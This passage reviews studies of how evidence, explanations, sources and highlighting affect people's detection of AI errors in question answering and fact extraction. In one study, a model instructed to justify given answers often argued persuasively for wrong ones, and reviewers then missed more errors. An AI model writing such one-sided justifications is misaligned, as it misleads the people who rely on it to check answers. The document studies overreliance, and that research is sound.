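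People who saw the full explanation still accepted half of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had told them that about half of the answers were wrong. The gain may have been so small partly because all three groups had a short passage in front of them and could look for the answer themselves with little extra effort. A real system would probably help less than the handwritten explanations did, because it could link the wrong phrases or choose the wrong sentence.

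### Evidence on a screen and read aloud

Evidence made a larger difference when people had no other way to check. González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, used questions people had typed into Google. A 2020 system searched Wikipedia for the answers. Seventy-five crowd workers did each of seven versions of the task, and each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting one.

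Some participants heard the answer, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read it on a screen. Participants who were given evidence also got the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

| What people got | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% | About 76% | 60% |
| The same, with a spoken sentence of evidence | 75.6% | About 85% | 66% |
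| Sentence of evidence on screen | 74.7% | About 81% | 68% |
| Paragraph of evidence on screen | 77.6% | About 85% | 70% |

The shares of right answers accepted are calculated from the other two columns. With evidence, people caught more errors and accepted more right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The coloured links in Highlighted Chain of Thought, by contrast, made students faster but worse at catching errors.

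Two design choices probably made the evidence look more helpful than it would be in practice. First, the researchers removed questions where the system had given the right answer with an irrelevant passage, so an irrelevant passage was a sure sign of an error, which it wouldn't be in real use. Second, no group saw the answer and confidence on a screen without evidence. The comparison group listened to answers without evidence, so some of the improvement in the groups who read evidence may have come from reading instead of listening. The comparison between spoken versions doesn't have this second problem, and there the sentence clearly helped.

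The results for the spoken paragraph show how much the effort of checking matters. It took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, compared with about 15 for the question, answer and single sentence. People who heard it were right 70.4% of the time, not significantly more often than people who heard only the answer and confidence. But the same paragraph produced the best results on screen, where a reader can jump to the relevant line and go back to it.

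A shorter text isn't always easier to check, either. González and colleagues also wrote one-sentence summaries that included extra information from the paragraph. These were as short as the single evidence sentences, but listeners rated them as longer and were right only 71.3% of the time.

### A passage that contradicts the answer, and one that nobody marked

Even when the evidence refutes an answer, people may not read far enough to notice. One question in the study by González and colleagues was how many teams are in baseball's National League. The system answered 30, with 60% confidence. The sentence it gave as evidence began, "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but went on to include the American League and ended, "with 15 teams in each league".

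A reader who looks for "30" and "National League" finds both within a few words and may accept the answer. If she finishes the sentence, she learns that 30 is the total for two leagues and that the right answer is 15. She would have to read only a few more words, but she has no reason to if she thinks she has already confirmed the answer.

Highlighting "15 teams in each league" would show her the contradiction, but highlighting the opening words would encourage her to stop too soon. Software that looks for words shared by the question and the answer would probably highlight the opening words. About 40% of the people who gave useful feedback on the on-screen paragraphs wanted key items highlighted. That might make the paragraphs faster to check, but it might also remove part of their advantage over single sentences.

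In the second case, the text that would refute the answer isn't highlighted. González and colleagues give the example of a beer review that says "the smell was delicious" and then "but the taste made me puke". Suppose a classifier labels this review positive and highlights the phrase about the smell. Someone checking the label can confirm that the phrase is in the review and that it is praise. Studying the phrase more carefully won't reveal the error, because the evidence against the label is in the words about the taste, which a busy reader may skip like any other unmarked text.

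In the formula, k is high for the baseball answer if the reader finishes the sentence, but zero for the beer label if she checks only the highlight. González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped in their experiment, though it had not helped in studies of reviews, partly because one good passage can settle a factual question, while another sentence can always change the overall verdict on a review.

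Most of the misleading evidence in their study neither supported nor contradicted the answer. People frequently accepted wrong answers on the same 30% of questions. In 60% to 65% of these cases, the evidence made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, and its evidence said only that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. That evidence was true and didn't conflict with the answer, so to catch the error, people had to notice that it didn't mention adoptive parents and treat the omission as a reason for doubt. Another 30% to 35% of the cases were like the baseball example, where words in the evidence overlapped with words in the question.

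### Full articles, retrieved passages and written explanations

A shortcut helps a reviewer who has the full source if it lets her catch as many errors in less time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. Each of 162 people judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

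One group could open the full article. A second could open the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the type of information requested, according to a standard search formula. A third could open an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. The second and third groups couldn't see the full article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
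| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Agreement rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Wrongful rejection | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The error detection and wrongful rejection rates are estimates calculated from accuracy and the agreement rate, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Both shortcuts saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with written explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group. They trusted the AI's answers more, even though they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the articles or paragraphs.

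By signal detection formulas, sensitivity was about 1.97 with the full article, 1.87 with the paragraphs and 1.83 with the explanations. These rough figures suggest that the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, which is higher here when people accept answers more readily, was about 0.35, 0.07 and 1.16 in the same order. Compared with the full article, the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, and the paragraphs made them more suspicious.

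If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, people shown explanations would miss about 30 errors and wrongly reject about 18 right answers. Those shown paragraphs would miss about 10 errors but wrongly reject about 150 right answers. Those shown the full article would miss about 13 and wrongly reject about 87. Paragraphs are therefore a good trade-off if someone can quickly recheck the rejected answers, but less so if each rejection creates a lot of extra work.

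The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong, but the model was actually instructed to justify the answer. It still sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong, but often it argued for a conclusion it had been given. The experiment is strong evidence against using that kind of explanation as a check. It is weaker evidence against using explanations from a model instructed to look for errors, or to give the case for and against an answer.

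The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, but the latter difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some wrong answers are harder to check than others. For example, one article reported that leaving out food for predators reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%, and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. A deliberately wrong summary gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. A reader shown a paragraph with the real figures would quickly doubt the summary.

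Another wrong answer listed the article's recommendations as seasonal feeding stations, restrictions on hunting permits and a public education campaign. The article did recommend feeding, so part of the list would look right. To reject the rest, a reader has to make sure that the article never recommends restricting permits, and three paragraphs can't show that. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs couldn't confirm it. That would explain why people with paragraphs accepted particularly few lists and summaries.

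### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots often add an explanation and links to sources to their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of these features. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes/no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, people saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which the researchers had prepared in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

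| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with explanations | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicted itself | Not tested | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

As in the study by Irons and colleagues, the explanations made people more willing to accept whatever the AI said. Sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A source can let the reader check the answer against something the chatbot didn't write, whereas the explanation comes from the same system as the answer and may repeat its mistake.

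A smaller study by the same researchers suggests how this works. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 11 cases, someone reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these the person had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources and spotted the mistake. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

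A contradiction is even quicker to check, because the reader needs only the response. One participant received a ChatGPT response claiming that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. These claims can't both be true, so even a reader who knows nothing about the Olympics has a reason to look further.

The evidence about contradictions is weaker than the evidence about explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally, in the explanations for 3 of the 12 wrong answers, rather than adding them at random. Those questions may have differed in other ways that made people more doubtful.

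The choice of questions may also have increased overreliance. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On a yes/no question, most people's own guess was therefore wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often agreed with what people already believed. This makes the benefit of sources more impressive, but the effects could be much larger or smaller for everyday questions.

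### What it means when a check finds nothing

A reviewer who checks an answer and finds no conflict will usually feel more confident in it. How much more confident she should be depends on how often the check would have exposed an error. If it exposes a share k of wrong answers and never raises a false alarm, the chance that an answer is wrong after passing the check is

q × (1 − k) / [q × (1 − k) + (1 − q)]

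where q is again the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. In Kim's materials, a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. If that rate held for this chatbot, finding no contradiction would reduce the chance of an error only from 20% to about 16%.

Suppose instead that the screen shows a passage from the source, and that the passage conflicts with 90% of wrong answers. If the reader notices every conflict, the chance of an error falls to about 2% when she finds none. If she notices only two-thirds of the conflicts, as might happen with sentences like the one about baseball, she catches just 60% of wrong answers, and an answer in which she finds no conflict still has about a 9% chance of being wrong.

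The reviewer can't learn these rates from a single passage. An organisation could estimate them by mixing known errors into the answers she reviews, much as Irons and colleagues did, and counting how often the displayed text conflicts with the answer and how often reviewers notice. It would need separate estimates for simple facts and for lists or summaries, because the kind of passage that usually reveals a wrong location may rarely reveal an invented recommendation.
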